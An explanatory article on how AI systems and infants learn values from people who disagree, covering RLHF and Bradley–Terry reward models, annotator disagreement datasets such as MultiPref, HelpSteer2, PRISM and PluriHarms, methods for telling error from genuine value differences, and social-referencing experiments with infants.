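# Learning values by watching humans who disagree with each other

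## What does it mean to learn values by watching people, and where does disagreement enter?

Value learning means working out what people care about from how they act and respond, rather than from a list of rules. Children do it from infancy. Developers deliberately train AI systems to do something similar, because nobody has managed to write down, in a form a computer can optimise, what makes an answer considerate or a summary good. Disagreement enters because people respond differently to the same thing. One relative winces at a blunt remark that another finds refreshing, and a learner who watches them both has to decide what to conclude from the conflicting reactions.

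### Actions, reactions and choices

A patient who has just received a bad diagnosis asks what to expect. Someone who wants to learn how to answer could listen to how doctors talk to such patients, watch the faces of the people in the room as they hear an answer, or show people two possible answers and ask which is better.

Listening to the doctors and then talking as they do is imitation. In machine learning, imitation learning means training a system to act as demonstrators do. A demonstrator is a person whose actions the learner copies or explains. Imitation learning only works if somebody can perform the behaviour. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) point out in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* that people can often recognise good behaviour that they could not demonstrate, such as the movements of a robot with many joints and a body quite unlike a human's.

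Psychologists call it social referencing when a learner watches another person's face for an emotional reaction to decide how to treat something uncertain. The person whose reaction the learner watches is called an observer. Social referencing appears at 7 to 10 months of age, according to the review *Determining the Function of Social Referencing* (Ehli, Wolf and colleagues, 2020). Psychologists still dispute whether infants who look up at an adult want information or comfort. Looking up would count as learning what the adult thinks of the object only if the infant wants information.

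Machines can learn from reactions too, with some difficulty. In *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2020), 17 people watched a simulated taxi that gained 6 points for a passenger and lost 1 for hitting a roadblock or 5 for hitting a parked car. The viewers' pay depended on the taxi's score. A neural network trained on films of their faces learned to rank the three events by value. The reactions were hard to interpret, however. When six of the researchers tried the same ranking by eye, five did better than random guessing on average, but only one by a statistically significant margin. The researchers note that a smile can express satisfaction or frustration.

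Written reactions are also hard to interpret. *WildReward* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) examined 10,000 messages that users sent after receiving a chatbot's answer. About 82% did not evaluate the answer, 17% were negative and 1% were positive. Some of the complaints came from users whom the chatbot had correctly refused to help. The researchers used another language model to find these complaints, and corrected about 572 labels in a dataset of roughly 186,000. They then trained a reward model on the data, which is a function, learned from people's judgments, that scores each option. On test cases where refusing was the right answer, their smaller reward model preferred the refusal 90.4% of the time, compared with 28.5% without the corrections. To keep the model from learning that refusing is bad, the researchers had decided that these users' reactions should not count.

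Asking people to pick between two answers avoids much of this guesswork. Preference learning means inferring what people value from their choices. An annotator is someone who labels or compares a machine's outputs on request. Christiano and colleagues asked annotators for comparisons rather than numerical scores because people found comparisons easier to give in some tasks, and the comparisons were just as useful for training the system.

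*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) treats all three sources of evidence as choices from a set of options, where a person is more likely to choose an option the more reward it brings. For a comparison, the set contains the two options on offer. For a demonstration, it contains everything the demonstrator could have done instead. For a punishment, it contains what the robot did and what the person expected it to do, and punishing the robot counts as choosing the latter. The learner then shifts its beliefs towards the reward function that would have made the observed choice likely. But the scheme has only one reward function, belonging to "the human", and no obvious place for two humans who want different things.

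### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

The best-known form of preference learning is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Christiano and colleagues showed in 2017 that it could train simulated robots and programs that play Atari games. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) used it at OpenAI to turn the language model GPT-3 into InstructGPT, which follows instructions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes RLHF as one of several stages developers now use to refine a language model, alongside newer training on problems whose answers a program can check. Human feedback is left mostly with style and other preferences that are hard to quantify, and one would expect people to differ on these.

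The procedure has four steps, which developers can repeat:

1. Sample outputs. The system produces several answers to the same prompt.
2. Collect comparisons. Annotators say which answers they prefer. For InstructGPT, about 40 contractors ranked between four and nine answers at a time, and the researchers broke each ranking into pairs.
3. Fit a reward model. The developers train a second network to give each answer a score that predicts the annotators' choices.
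4. Train against it. The system produces new answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty keeps the system from drifting too far from where it started.

Developers train a system with a reward model instead of having people reward it directly, partly because training takes far more judgments than anyone could supply by hand. A reward model can also keep guiding a learner when nobody is there to reward it, a reason that applies to children too. In *Value Internalization*, Rong and Kleiman-Weiner (2024) simulated a learner whose caregiver rewarded it for reaching a green square on a small grid. The learner soon stopped going there after the caregiver left, but a learner that had built its own model of the caregiver's rewards carried on as before. The simulation had only one caregiver, so the learner never had to reconcile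 rewards from caregivers who disagreed.

Fitting the reward model requires some assumption about how scores turn into choices. The standard one is the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance of preferring one option to another is a logistic function of the difference between their scores:

P(y preferred to z) = 1/(1 + exp(−(r(y) − r(z))))

Here r(y) and r(z) are the scores of answers y and z. If the scores are equal, y has a 50% chance of being chosen. A lead of 1 raises that to 73%, and a lead of 3 raises it to 95%. Fitting means finding the scores that make the annotators' actual choices as probable as possible. Only differences between scores matter, because adding the same amount to every score changes none of the predictions (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*).

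### One set of values behind every choice

The formula has a term for each answer but none for the person choosing, so it predicts the same chance for every annotator. Liu and colleagues state the assumption behind this, that all annotators share the same underlying preferences. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) write in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that this makes annotators interchangeable and treats conflict between them as noise around a common truth. Christiano and colleagues also allowed for such noise by assuming a 10% chance on every comparison that the person answers at random.

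Suppose 100 people compare two answers and 55 choose the first. Fitted to that comparison alone, the Bradley–Terry model scores the first answer about 0.2 higher than the second. The gap would be the same whether all 100 people were nearly indifferent, each 55% likely to pick the first answer, or 55 people would always pick the first and 45 would always pick the second. A developer would probably want to treat these two cases differently, but couldn't tell them apart from the fitted scores.

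Ouyang and colleagues report that their annotators agreed with one another about 73% of the time, where chance would give 50%. Leaving ties aside, that rate would result if every question split people 84 to 16, or if everybody agreed on 46% of the questions and split evenly on the rest. Telling these apart takes several labels on the same comparison, but OpenAI had a single contractor label most comparisons to save money. When developers do collect several labels, Halpern and colleagues report that they often take a majority vote before fitting anything, which removes the minority's judgments before the reward model is trained.

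Assuming that people share values is sometimes reasonable. When people judge whether a sum is correct, disagreement is mostly error, and pooling their answers helps. Ouyang and colleagues also found some evidence that their annotators had similar preferences. They trained reward models on four-fifths of the annotators and tested them on the remaining fifth. The models predicted the unseen annotators' choices 69.6% of the time, compared with 72.4% for the annotators they had trained on. But the annotators were mostly English-speaking people in the United States or Southeast Asia, hired through two firms and working from OpenAI's instructions, so the result is little evidence of how well their preferences would match anyone else's. Ouyang and colleagues also wrote that no system can match everyone's preferences at once.

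Whether dissent is an error also depends on the annotators' role. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three possibilities. Annotators may stand in for the developer, in which case one who departs from the developer's view has made a mistake. They may provide evidence, and if that evidence is about what a community thinks, a 55–45 split is the finding, which is lost if the result is recorded as a yes. Or they may have authority, like a small legislature representing the public, and then the question is how to treat the losing side fairly. Coyne places InstructGPT in the first category because its developers wrote openly that they were aligning it to their own preferences. Many other projects never specify a role, so their annotators have to guess which one they have.

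A developer who ignores all this still resolves the disagreement somehow. An aggregation rule is any procedure that turns several people's preferences into one ranking, choice or policy. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) argues that the formula a developer minimises in training acts as an aggregation rule, often one that nobody has examined. Ordinary reward modelling, for example, resembles a voting rule from the 18th century.

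### A divided audience for bad news

Suppose an AI assistant can answer the patient with the bad diagnosis in one of three ways. Answer A gives the survival figures frankly, answer B offers evasive reassurance, and answer C gently tells the patient that there are figures and gives them on request. Of 100 observers, 55 rank A over C over B, and 45 rank C over B over A. The invented numbers below show how much each group values each answer on a scale from 0 to 1.

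| Answer | Value to each of the 55 | Value to each of the 45 | Average over all 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: frank numbers | 1 | 0 | 0.55 |
| B: evasive reassurance | 0 | 0.5 | 0.225 |
| C: numbers offered gently, on request | 0.9 | 1 | 0.945 |

The 55 people who want frankness prefer A, but they like C nearly as much. The other 45 think frank numbers are the worst thing the assistant could say, worse even than an evasive answer. So C has by far the highest average rating, although A would beat either of the other answers by 55 votes to 45.

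The learner cannot see this table. It sees only choices, which do not show intensity, meaning how strongly a person prefers one option to another. An observer who would barely notice the switch from A to C produces the same record as one who would be appalled by it. Even if the learner could see the values, it would need a reason to average them, because averaging assumes that a 1 means as much to one person as to another. More data of the same kind would not help, because a thousand observers in the same proportions would split 550 to 450, and this would only make the learner surer of the split.

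The learner could respond to this disagreement in three ways. Under the majority approach, it adopts what more than half of the observers favour, which here is A. The weighted approach counts some observers' reactions more than others', perhaps because those observers have received such a diagnosis themselves. C overtakes A if each of the 45 observers who favour C counts for a quarter more than each of the 55 who favour A. Under the pluralistic approach, the learner keeps both sets of values instead of merging them, so the assistant might find out which kind of patient it is talking to before it answers.

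## Why do people react differently to the same thing?

Two people may give opposite answers to the same question because one made a mistake or wasn't paying attention. They may have imagined different situations because the question left something out. One may know something the other doesn't, or they may want different things.

All four causes can produce the same data, but a learner should respond differently to each. In the bad-news example, 55 of 100 observers preferred frank survival figures (answer A) to figures offered gently on request (answer C). The table gives four invented explanations for that split.

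| Cause | What lies behind the 55–45 split | Sensible response |
|---|---|---|
| Error or inattention | All 100 prefer A, but 90 click without reading and half of those land on C | Get more answers, or more careful ones, and use A |
| Missing context | Everyone would give A to a patient who wants figures and C to a frightened one; 55 pictured the first patient and 45 the second | Find out which patient is asking |
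| Different information | 45 know that the figures predate a better treatment; the other 55 would switch to C if they knew | Share the information and ask again |
| Different values or tastes | Everyone pictures the same patient and knows the same facts; 55 care more about candour and 45 about comfort | Choose between the majority, weighted and pluralistic approaches |

A larger sample helps if the cause is inattention, because the random clicks cancel out and A keeps its lead. If the cause is missing information, more data makes the learner more confident in A, which nobody would choose if they knew about the new treatment. The observers disagree about what matters only in the last row. Even an infant who sees an adult grimace at a toy has to work out whether the toy is bad or the adult just dislikes it.

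### Why the votes alone cannot show the cause

Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, worked out exactly how much a set of anonymous forced choices reveals. Count a choice of A as +1 and a choice of C as −1. Each person has a lean, which is the average answer they would give if they faced the question many times. Three quantities then describe the group:

- μ is the average lean across everyone.
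- τ is the variance of the leans between people, or how much they persistently disagree.
- α is the share of answers that would be a tie, a refusal or "can't say" if the form allowed it.

Suppose that people without a preference pick by tossing a fair coin. The chance of seeing an A is then (1 + μ)/2, so a 55–45 split gives μ = 0.1. It says nothing more about τ and α than that they satisfy two inequalities:

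α ≤ 1 − |μ| and τ ≤ 1 − α − μ²

With μ = 0.1, α can be anything from 0 to 0.9. If α is 0, τ can be anything from 0 to 0.99. So no test that uses only the votes can reliably distinguish two firm camps from a nearly indifferent crowd, however many votes there are.

The problem is also harder than the result suggests. Observers would form firm camps, with a high τ, whether they pictured different patients, knew different facts or held different values. Even if a learner could measure τ and rule out carelessness as the main cause, it still wouldn't know which of these three explained the disagreement.

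### What annotators disagree about

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed study of disagreement in preference data. It uses two datasets in which several people judged the same pair of chatbot answers. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs, each judged by four annotators. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs, each judged by three to five annotators who scored both answers from 1 to 5 for helpfulness. Annotators disagreed about which answer was better on 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs, excluding pairs where everyone was indifferent or nearly so. On 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs, some annotators strongly preferred one answer while others strongly preferred the other.

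The researchers read 100 contested pairs from each dataset and sorted the apparent reasons for disagreement into ten categories, which fall into four classes: the task, the style of the response, refusals and errors. One disagreement can have several causes, so the percentages add up to more than 100.

| Class and category | What is in dispute | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task: underspecification | What the user was asking for | 20% | 22% |
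| Style: verbosity | How much detail to give | 38% | 44% |
| Style: format | Whether to use paragraphs, lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Style: aesthetic taste | Which piece of creative writing is better | 14% | 22% |
| Style: complexity | How much the reader already knows | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals: safety | Whether the request is unsafe | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals: capabilities | Whether the system could have done the task | 4% | 4% |
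| Refusals: comply or refuse | Whether to help at all | 5% | 4% |
| Refusals: refuse or refuse | Which way of declining is better | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | Whether an answer contains a mistake, and how much it matters | 14% | 24% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that individual preferences influence more than 75% of the disagreements, and that annotator error does not explain most of them. Several of the categories fit the four causes well. Underspecified tasks lack context, and so do disputes about complexity, since an annotator who imagines a beginner will want a different explanation from one who imagines an expert. Disagreements about verbosity, format and aesthetics look like matters of taste, and those about refusals often involve values.

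The "errors" row covers mistakes in the chatbot's answers, such as invented facts, which some annotators missed or minded less than others. It does not cover mistakes by careless annotators. The researchers inferred the causes of disagreement by reading the answers and did not ask the annotators for their reasons. If one answer is 356 words long and the other 53, verbosity could plausibly explain a disagreement, but an annotator clicking at random could produce the same result. When three of the researchers independently labelled 50 further pairs from each dataset, their agreement on the full set of causes was just under 0.6, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. The study is therefore good evidence about what contested pairs look like, but weaker evidence that the annotators held firm opinions about them.

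Differences in knowledge seem to explain at most part of the disagreement. Two of the four annotators on each MultiPref pair were ordinary crowdworkers and two were screened experts. In *Whose Gold?*, Jha (2026) looked at the 2,885 pairs on which the two crowdworkers agreed with each other and so did the two experts. The experts and the crowdworkers chose opposite winners on 9.2% of these pairs. But across the whole dataset, the two experts gave different verdicts on 50.1% of pairs, counting a tie as a verdict. Some of the gap between experts and crowdworkers could also come from taste rather than knowledge.

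### What reward models and model judges do with divided items

Zhang and colleagues then tested whether reward models' scores reflect disagreement between people. Ideally, a reward model would give two answers similar scores when people disagree about which is better, and very different scores when everyone prefers the same one. The researchers used the size of this gap to guess which of two pairs of answers was contested. With ordinary reward models, the guess was right 40% to 49% of the time, while chance would give 50%. Training on every annotator's label instead of the majority's made little difference. Reward models that also predicted how much people's scores would vary did better, but the best of them reached only 62% on MultiPref and 65% on HelpSteer2.

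Developers also use language models as judges, to compare answers without paying people. On MultiPref, the judge that the researchers tested picked a winner in 73.8% of pairs where people disagreed and 73.1% of pairs where they agreed. On HelpSteer2, it picked a winner somewhat less often when people disagreed (57.3%) than when they agreed (64.6%).

The judges also favor certain kinds of answers on divided items. The researchers examined the 50 prompts that their own model rated most divisive in WildBench, a public test that uses a model judge. In 21 of them, the disagreement was about whether to help or refuse, and the judge preferred the helpful answer every time. In six others, one chatbot had asked the user to clarify an ambiguous request, and the judge marked it down in five. Training an assistant to ask when context is missing, which is the sensible response in the table of causes,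 would therefore lower the assistant's test scores.

### When people disagree with themselves

Other evidence suggests that much disagreement comes from unreliable labelling. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) starts from a 1964 finding by the political scientist Philip Converse. When pollsters asked people the same political question months apart, many gave answers so unstable that they seemed to have no opinion at all. They answered anyway, perhaps to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. They were not careless in the usual sense, but their answers are no better evidence of their values than careless ones.

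The researchers looked for the same thing in PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbot answers. They found 44 cases in which a person gave identical answers from the same model to the same prompt ratings at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. One annotator rated a chatbot's friendly reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The researchers judged that the person had no real preference in 25 of the 44 cases and seemed to have made up a judgment on the spot in 14 more. One annotator rated a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and later at 54, and could reasonably have seen it as balanced the first time and evasive the second.

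These proportions apply only to ratings that had already changed. It is hard to say how common the problem is. The share of near-identical pairs in PRISM with conflicting scores is 20% in the paper's main analysis, but about 55% in an appendix robustness check that counts far more pairs.

The wording of a request also affects how people react to it. PluriHarms is a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful it would be for an AI system to answer various prompts. It includes three pairs of prompts that the researchers considered equivalent in meaning. In 16.7% of cases, the same person's ratings of the two versions differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's controls and 0 to another request for much the same thing.

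The paper's best-known result is that filtering out inconsistent annotators reverses the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of PluriHarms prompts. This doesn't prove that unreliable people were deciding the outcome, because the filter doesn't use repeat answers to the same prompt. It measures how much a person's ratings vary across different prompts on one theme, such as self-harm, compared with random selections of that person's ratings. Someone who rates every prompt on the theme close to 100 will therefore look more consistent than someone who carefully separates mild prompts from severe ones. This could partly explain why the "consistent" half of the annotators gave harm ratings 13 points higher on average.

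The appendix gives another reason for caution. The researchers simulated panels of five annotators and compared their verdicts with those of panels drawn from everyone. The majority verdict changed for 17 prompts when only the more consistent half of annotators could vote, and for 11 when only the less consistent half could. This shows that small panels' verdicts depend heavily on who is on the panel, but not that the filtered verdicts are closer to what people value. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would produce better reward models.

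Removing a few bad annotators would not fix the inconsistency. Age, education, politics and personality explained almost none of it in PluriHarms, and it varied more between themes than between people. Some methods estimate each annotator's accuracy and give less weight to the less accurate annotators, but a single score per person would not reflect that someone has firm views on privacy and none on economics.

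*Diverging Preferences* and Ghafouri and colleagues' paper can both be right. An annotator might choose the shorter answer because it is shorter, then choose the longer one next week. The annotator's disagreement with a colleague would then be about length, as Zhang and colleagues found, and also unstable, as Ghafouri and colleagues would predict. Disputes over formatting seem more likely to be unstable in this way than disputes over whether to help with a dangerous request, although the reactor ratings show that people can be inconsistent about those too.

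### When several answers are acceptable

People can also pick different answers without objecting to each other's choice. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 20 Malaysian participants to judge chatbot answers to 107 prompts about local life. For each prompt, three participants read three answers and could accept any number of them, including none. Participants accepted more than one answer 70% of the time. On 79% of the prompts, at least two answers were each accepted by at least two of the three participants.

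The researchers give the example of asking when Malaysia became independent. Someone thinking of the Federation of Malaya would answer 1957, while someone thinking of the larger country that Malaya formed with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore would answer 1963. A reward model that keeps only one winner would treat the other date as worse.

The 79% figure is about what chance would produce. Participants accepted 65% of the answers they saw, and if they had accepted answers at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would have had two or more answers with majority approval. On a stricter measure, all three judges accepted the same two or more answers on 21.5% of prompts, compared with about 18% expected by chance. So there is little sign that participants shared a view about which answers were acceptable. The more useful finding is that individuals regularly accepted several answers, which a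 forced choice would have hidden.

Chua and colleagues argue that forced choices make people appear to agree, since the data will always contain a winner. Forced choices can also create false disagreement, because two people who would be happy with either answer A or answer C may pick different ones. The learner doesn't need to take sides in such cases, since either answer would satisfy both people.

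### From noise to signal

Researchers who built language datasets used to assume that every item had one correct label and that disagreement between annotators was noise. Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025), in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, trace how this changed. Early datasets had expert annotators and narrow tasks, such as tagging parts of speech. Crowdsourcing then brought in many more annotators, and tasks such as detecting hate speech gave them more to disagree about. In 2015 Lora Aroyo and Chris Welty listed the belief in a single truth among the myths of annotation, and argued that disagreement can carry meaning. In 2022 Barbara Plank introduced the term human label variation for legitimate disagreement, as opposed to mistakes such as misreading the instructions or clicking the wrong button.

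PRISM, which Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues released in 2024, applied this thinking to chatbots on a large scale. It records the preferences of 1,500 people from 75 countries and keeps each person's ratings separate. It can show that people in different places tend to want different things, and Ghafouri and colleagues used it to check each person's responses for consistency. But the participants held their own conversations, so, as Jha points out, no two of them rated the same item. This means PRISM cannot show two people disagreeing about one answer.

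Xu and colleagues argue that developers should preserve disagreement as an end in itself (*Selbstzweck*) because it reflects the plurality of human values. If disagreement were worth keeping only because it improves a model's performance, a developer could reasonably discard it whenever it doesn't. They ask developers to recruit annotators who resemble the population the system will serve, to publish every annotator's labels, and to collect ratings as well as comparisons.

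The argument covers only genuine variation, and the researchers acknowledge that separating it from error is difficult. They cite *Diverging Preferences* as showing that fewer than a quarter of disagreements are annotation errors, but that figure counts flawed answers, not unreliable annotators. Ghafouri and colleagues would reverse the order and first check that there is a preference to preserve. That seems right for training, where preserving a random click as a minority view helps nobody. Xu and colleagues have the better case for storage, because nobody can check labels after merging them.

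### Telling the causes apart

Asking people the same question twice is the most direct test for error. Saravanan and colleagues prove that if you take the rate at which two different people disagree and subtract the rate at which one person disagrees with their own earlier answer, you get exactly τ/2, half the persistent disagreement.

When people split 55–45 between two answers, two chosen at random disagree 49.5% of the time. Compare this with how often people contradict themselves when asked the same question again. If the split comes from two firm camps, nobody changes their answer, and the gap between the two rates is the full 49.5 points. If 90% of people are clicking at random, people contradict themselves 45% of the time overall, and the gap shrinks to 4.5 points. A "no preference" button resolves the remaining ambiguity by showing how many people were indifferent.

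The rule assumes that the second answer is independent of the first, so people who remember their first answer will look more decided than they are. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest putting at least 20 other items between the two. They estimate that repeating 5% of the items would add $250 to a $5,000 project. That much repetition is enough to estimate an annotator's overall reliability, but not to diagnose a single question. In Saravanan and colleagues' simulations, each question had 512 ordinary answers and up to 64 repeated ones, whereas MultiPref has four answers per pair. Developers would have to pool similar questions and diagnose them together.

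Adding context can help show why people disagree. If they pictured different patients, describing the patient should bring their answers closer together. If only some of them knew about a new treatment, telling everyone about it should do the same. Disagreement that remains after both steps is more likely to be about values. But people also change their answers when only the wording changes, as the reactor prompts showed. To account for this, a developer could give some annotators the extra facts and others a reworded question with no new facts, then count only how much more the first group's answers change.

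*VariErr NLI* (2024) collected labels and written explanations from annotators deciding whether one sentence follows from another. The annotators then reviewed their own and their peers' explanations and rejected those that did not hold up. On a scale where 1 is perfect, agreement rose from 0.35 to 0.50 after self-review and to 0.69 after peer review was added. Much of what had looked like legitimate variation was error. Self-review is the safer check, since peers might also reject an unusual but sound reading.

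The reasons people give for their judgments can also indicate their values. *Labels have Human Values* (2026) grouped moral judgments by the values it inferred behind them and found much less disagreement within the groups, with almost none on two of its datasets. Part of this drop is built into the method, because a reason for a verdict usually reveals the verdict. A more convincing test would use the values someone expressed on earlier questions to predict their answer to a new one.

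Scores on separate criteria are easier to compare than written reasons. At ICLR, a machine-learning conference, reviewers rate a paper's contribution, soundness and presentation and also give it an overall score. Two reviewers who agree on the three criteria but not on the overall score probably weigh the criteria differently. If they disagree on soundness, one of them may have spotted a flaw that the other missed. In *Learning What Evaluators Value*, Kitch and Shah (2026) used the 2026 reviews to estimate how reviewers as a group turn criteria into overall scores. Under a simplified model of the conference's decisions, they estimate that nearly 16% of decisions would change if every reviewer combined the criteria in the same way. The method assumes that reviewers judge the criteria first, but some may settle on an overall score and then fill in the criteria to match.

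Someone who picks the shorter answer on question after question probably prefers short answers. Random clicking would not produce such a pattern, and neither would a fact that matters to only one question. Developers need to know which choices came from the same person to find these patterns, and often they don't. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) notes that preference datasets often include timestamps but do not reliably identify the annotator. The first release of HelpSteer2 contained only average scores.

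Even consistent disagreement can have a cause other than values. One annotator may always take "helpful" to mean informative, while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. Each would pass every repeat test, and they would disagree about the bad-news answers every time. They might still want the same thing for the patient, and a clearer instruction could end the disagreement.

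## What do infants do when adults react differently to the same thing?

Infants use adults' emotional reactions long before they can ask about them. Psychologists have studied this since the 1980s, almost always by showing an infant one adult with one clear reaction. Only a handful of experiments have shown infants conflicting reactions. The single-adult experiments are still relevant to disagreement because they show how much weight an infant gives a reaction and what the infant thinks it is about.

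### One adult, one reaction

The best-known experiment used a visual cliff, a glass-topped table with what looks like a drop in the middle. In 1985 Sorce and colleagues put 12-month-olds on one side of an apparent 30-centimetre drop while their mothers stood on the far side and posed an expression. Vaish, Grossmann and Woodward (2008), in *Not all emotions are created equal*, list how many infants crossed:

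| Mother's expression | Infants who crossed |
|---|---|
| Happiness | 14 of 19 (74%) |
| Interest | 11 of 15 (73%) |
| Anger | 2 of 18 (11%) |
| Fear | 0 of 17 (0%) |

The glass over the drop made the infants' obedience look nearly perfect when it wasn't. Karasik, Tamis-LeMonda and Adolph (2016) point out in *Decisions at the Brink* that 11 of the 17 infants whose mothers looked frightened went over the edge before turning back. Without the glass, they would have fallen. Each infant had only one trial, and about 40% dropped out. The 30-centimetre drop was also less ambiguous than the experimenters supposed. Twelve-month-old crawlers can safely manage drops of between 6 and 23 centimetres, depending on the infant, so it was too high for most of them.

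Karasik and colleagues used a real drop instead, adjustable from 0 to 90 centimetres, with an experimenter ready to catch anyone who fell. They first found the largest drop that each of 30 infants could usually manage. The mothers then either coaxed their infants down or warned them to stay put, at that height and at safer and riskier ones.

Eighteen-month-olds with about five months' walking experience followed their mothers' advice only when a step was neither clearly safe nor clearly dangerous. They walked off a 1-centimetre step despite their mothers' warnings, and they rarely tried to walk off a dangerous drop even when their mothers encouraged them. Experienced 12-month-old crawlers did much the same, although warnings also held them back at some heights they could manage. The infants had noticed the warnings they ignored, since they hesitated almost twice as long when their mothers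 discouraged them. They seem to have considered the advice but given more weight to what they could see and feel for themselves.

An earlier experiment with slopes changed how certain infants were by putting them in slippery Teflon-soled shoes. On an easy slope, 18-month-olds normally ignore their mothers' advice, but they began to follow it when they wore these shoes.

Relying on other people when your own evidence is poor is sensible, but you have to know that your evidence is poor. Twelve-month-olds who had been walking for about six weeks apparently didn't know this. They tried to walk off the 90-centimetre drop on 45% of trials when their mothers encouraged them and on 30% when their mothers told them to stop. On drops 6 centimetres beyond their borderline, warnings did not reduce their attempts.

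### Why a frown counts for more than a smile

The visual cliff experiment had no neutral condition for comparison, so its results don't show whether the happy faces encouraged infants to cross, the frightened faces stopped them, or both.

Several other experiments did include a neutral reaction. In one from 1987, mothers showed pleasure, disgust or no emotion towards a toy. Their 12-month-olds played less with the toy after disgust, but pleasure had no more effect than no emotion. In a 2001 experiment, mothers held their infants around the abdomen. When a toy appeared, they tensed their fingers and breathed in sharply, relaxed their grip, or kept it steady. Infants who felt the tense grip waited longer to touch the toy and touched it less. The relaxed grip made no difference. From studies like these, Vaish and colleagues conclude that infants have a negativity bias by 12 months, meaning that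 negative reactions influence them more than positive ones.

Adults may act out fear or disgust more intensely than happiness, which could explain the bias. Many researchers did not check for this, but two teams that did found the bias even though their positive and negative signals were about equally intense. Another possible explanation is harder to rule out. A new toy is already attractive, so a frown can lower an infant's interest in it much more than a smile can raise it.

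The bias also depends on age and on what researchers measure. Infants under six months tend to look longer at happy faces than at fearful or angry ones. Reider and colleagues (2022) call the evidence on infants' attention to negative faces inconsistent. The bias is clearest in what infants do with an object after an adult has reacted to it.

If a learner with this bias watches several people, the bias becomes a way of combining their reactions. Suppose that each negative reaction counts w times as much as each positive one, and that a share q of the observers react negatively. The learner avoids the object when the negative reactions outweigh the positive ones:

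wq > 1 − q, which is the same as q > 1/(1 + w)

If w is 1, the learner follows the majority. It avoids anything that more than a quarter of observers dislike if w is 3, or more than a tenth if w is 9. As w grows, each observer comes closer to having a veto.

Such a rule makes sense when one kind of mistake is more harmful than the other. For an infant, touching a hot stove is much worse than missing out on a good toy. If the share of alarmed adults is a reasonable estimate of the chance that an object is dangerous, then w should equal the harm from touching a dangerous object divided by the benefit of touching a safe one.

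In the bad-news example, 45 of the 100 observers dislike the frank survival figures. A learner would abandon that answer once it gave a wince about 1.22 times the weight of a smile. Unlike the weighted approach, this gives extra weight to a kind of reaction, whoever shows it. The gentle answer C would do well, since it is nobody's least favourite. But a learner with a large w would also avoid anything that a small minority disliked, which might rule out every answer on a subject like politics.

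### When the reactions conflict

Measuring w requires conflicting reactions, because an infant who sees only one adult cannot reveal it. Hirshberg (1990) studied 12-month-olds whose parents gave them opposite signals. In *Infants' Use of Conflicting Emotion Signals* (1996), Barrett and colleagues had a single adult give both signals.

In their study, an experimenter reacted to a new toy with happiness, anger or a conflicting mix of both while a 10-month-old watched. The researchers measured ambivalence by whether the infant's own face showed both positive and negative emotion. They measured uncertainty by whether the infant looked at the experimenter often or for a long time, or was reluctant to approach the toy. Conflicting signals produced more ambivalence than anger alone. Infants were more uncertain when the experimenter showed anger, whether or not she also showed happiness. There was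 some evidence that infants were most unsettled when a clear signal of one emotion followed a clear signal of the other.

The uncertainty result is better evidence about anger than about conflict, because an adult's anger alone should make an infant reluctant to approach a toy, even if the infant isn't torn. The ambivalence result is more specific to conflict, but it could be explained in two ways. The infants may have had mixed feelings about the toy, or they may have mirrored each of the adult's expressions.

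The inconsistent reactions also came from one person, which matters because an infant who sees the same adult delighted and then furious could decide that the toy has changed or that this adult isn't worth consulting. Neither conclusion would be reasonable if two adults disagreed with each other but each reacted the same way every time.

*Emotional Consensus Matters* (Fang and Xiao, 2025) came closer to testing real disagreement. Fang and Xiao showed 74 toddlers aged 12 to 24 months videos of eight women over Zoom. Four of the women reacted to one unfamiliar object, and the other four talked neutrally about a second object. A happy woman said "Wow, I really love this toy!" and a sad woman said she didn't like it. The toddlers then saw the two objects side by side four times, for five seconds each time, while a camera recorded where they looked.

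In the first experiment, 39 toddlers went through an all-happy condition and an all-sad one. In the second, 35 other toddlers went through two mixed conditions. A toddler with no preference between the objects would spend 50% of the looking time on each.

| Reactions of the four women | Looking time spent on their object | Average number of gaze switches between objects |
|---|---|---|
| All happy | 46.8% | 2.90 |
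| All sad | 45.2% | 2.51 |
| Two happy, two sad | 51.5% | 3.09 |
| Two sad, two neutral | 50.9% | 3.08 |

When Fang and Xiao pooled the conditions, toddlers spent 51.35% of their looking time on the object after mixed reactions and 46.11% after consistent ones (p = .028). They conclude that mixed reactions encourage toddlers to explore, perhaps to resolve the uncertainty.

The evidence for this is thin, though it would be an appealing finding, since looking for more information is often the right response to disagreement. The comparison is between two experiments with different children, and those who saw mixed reactions were almost three months younger on average. The toddlers in the first experiment looked slightly less at the emotion-linked object whether the women loved it or disliked it. Consistency could explain this, but so could some difference between the two groups of children.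 Randomly assigning toddlers to consistent or mixed reactions would have helped to separate these explanations.

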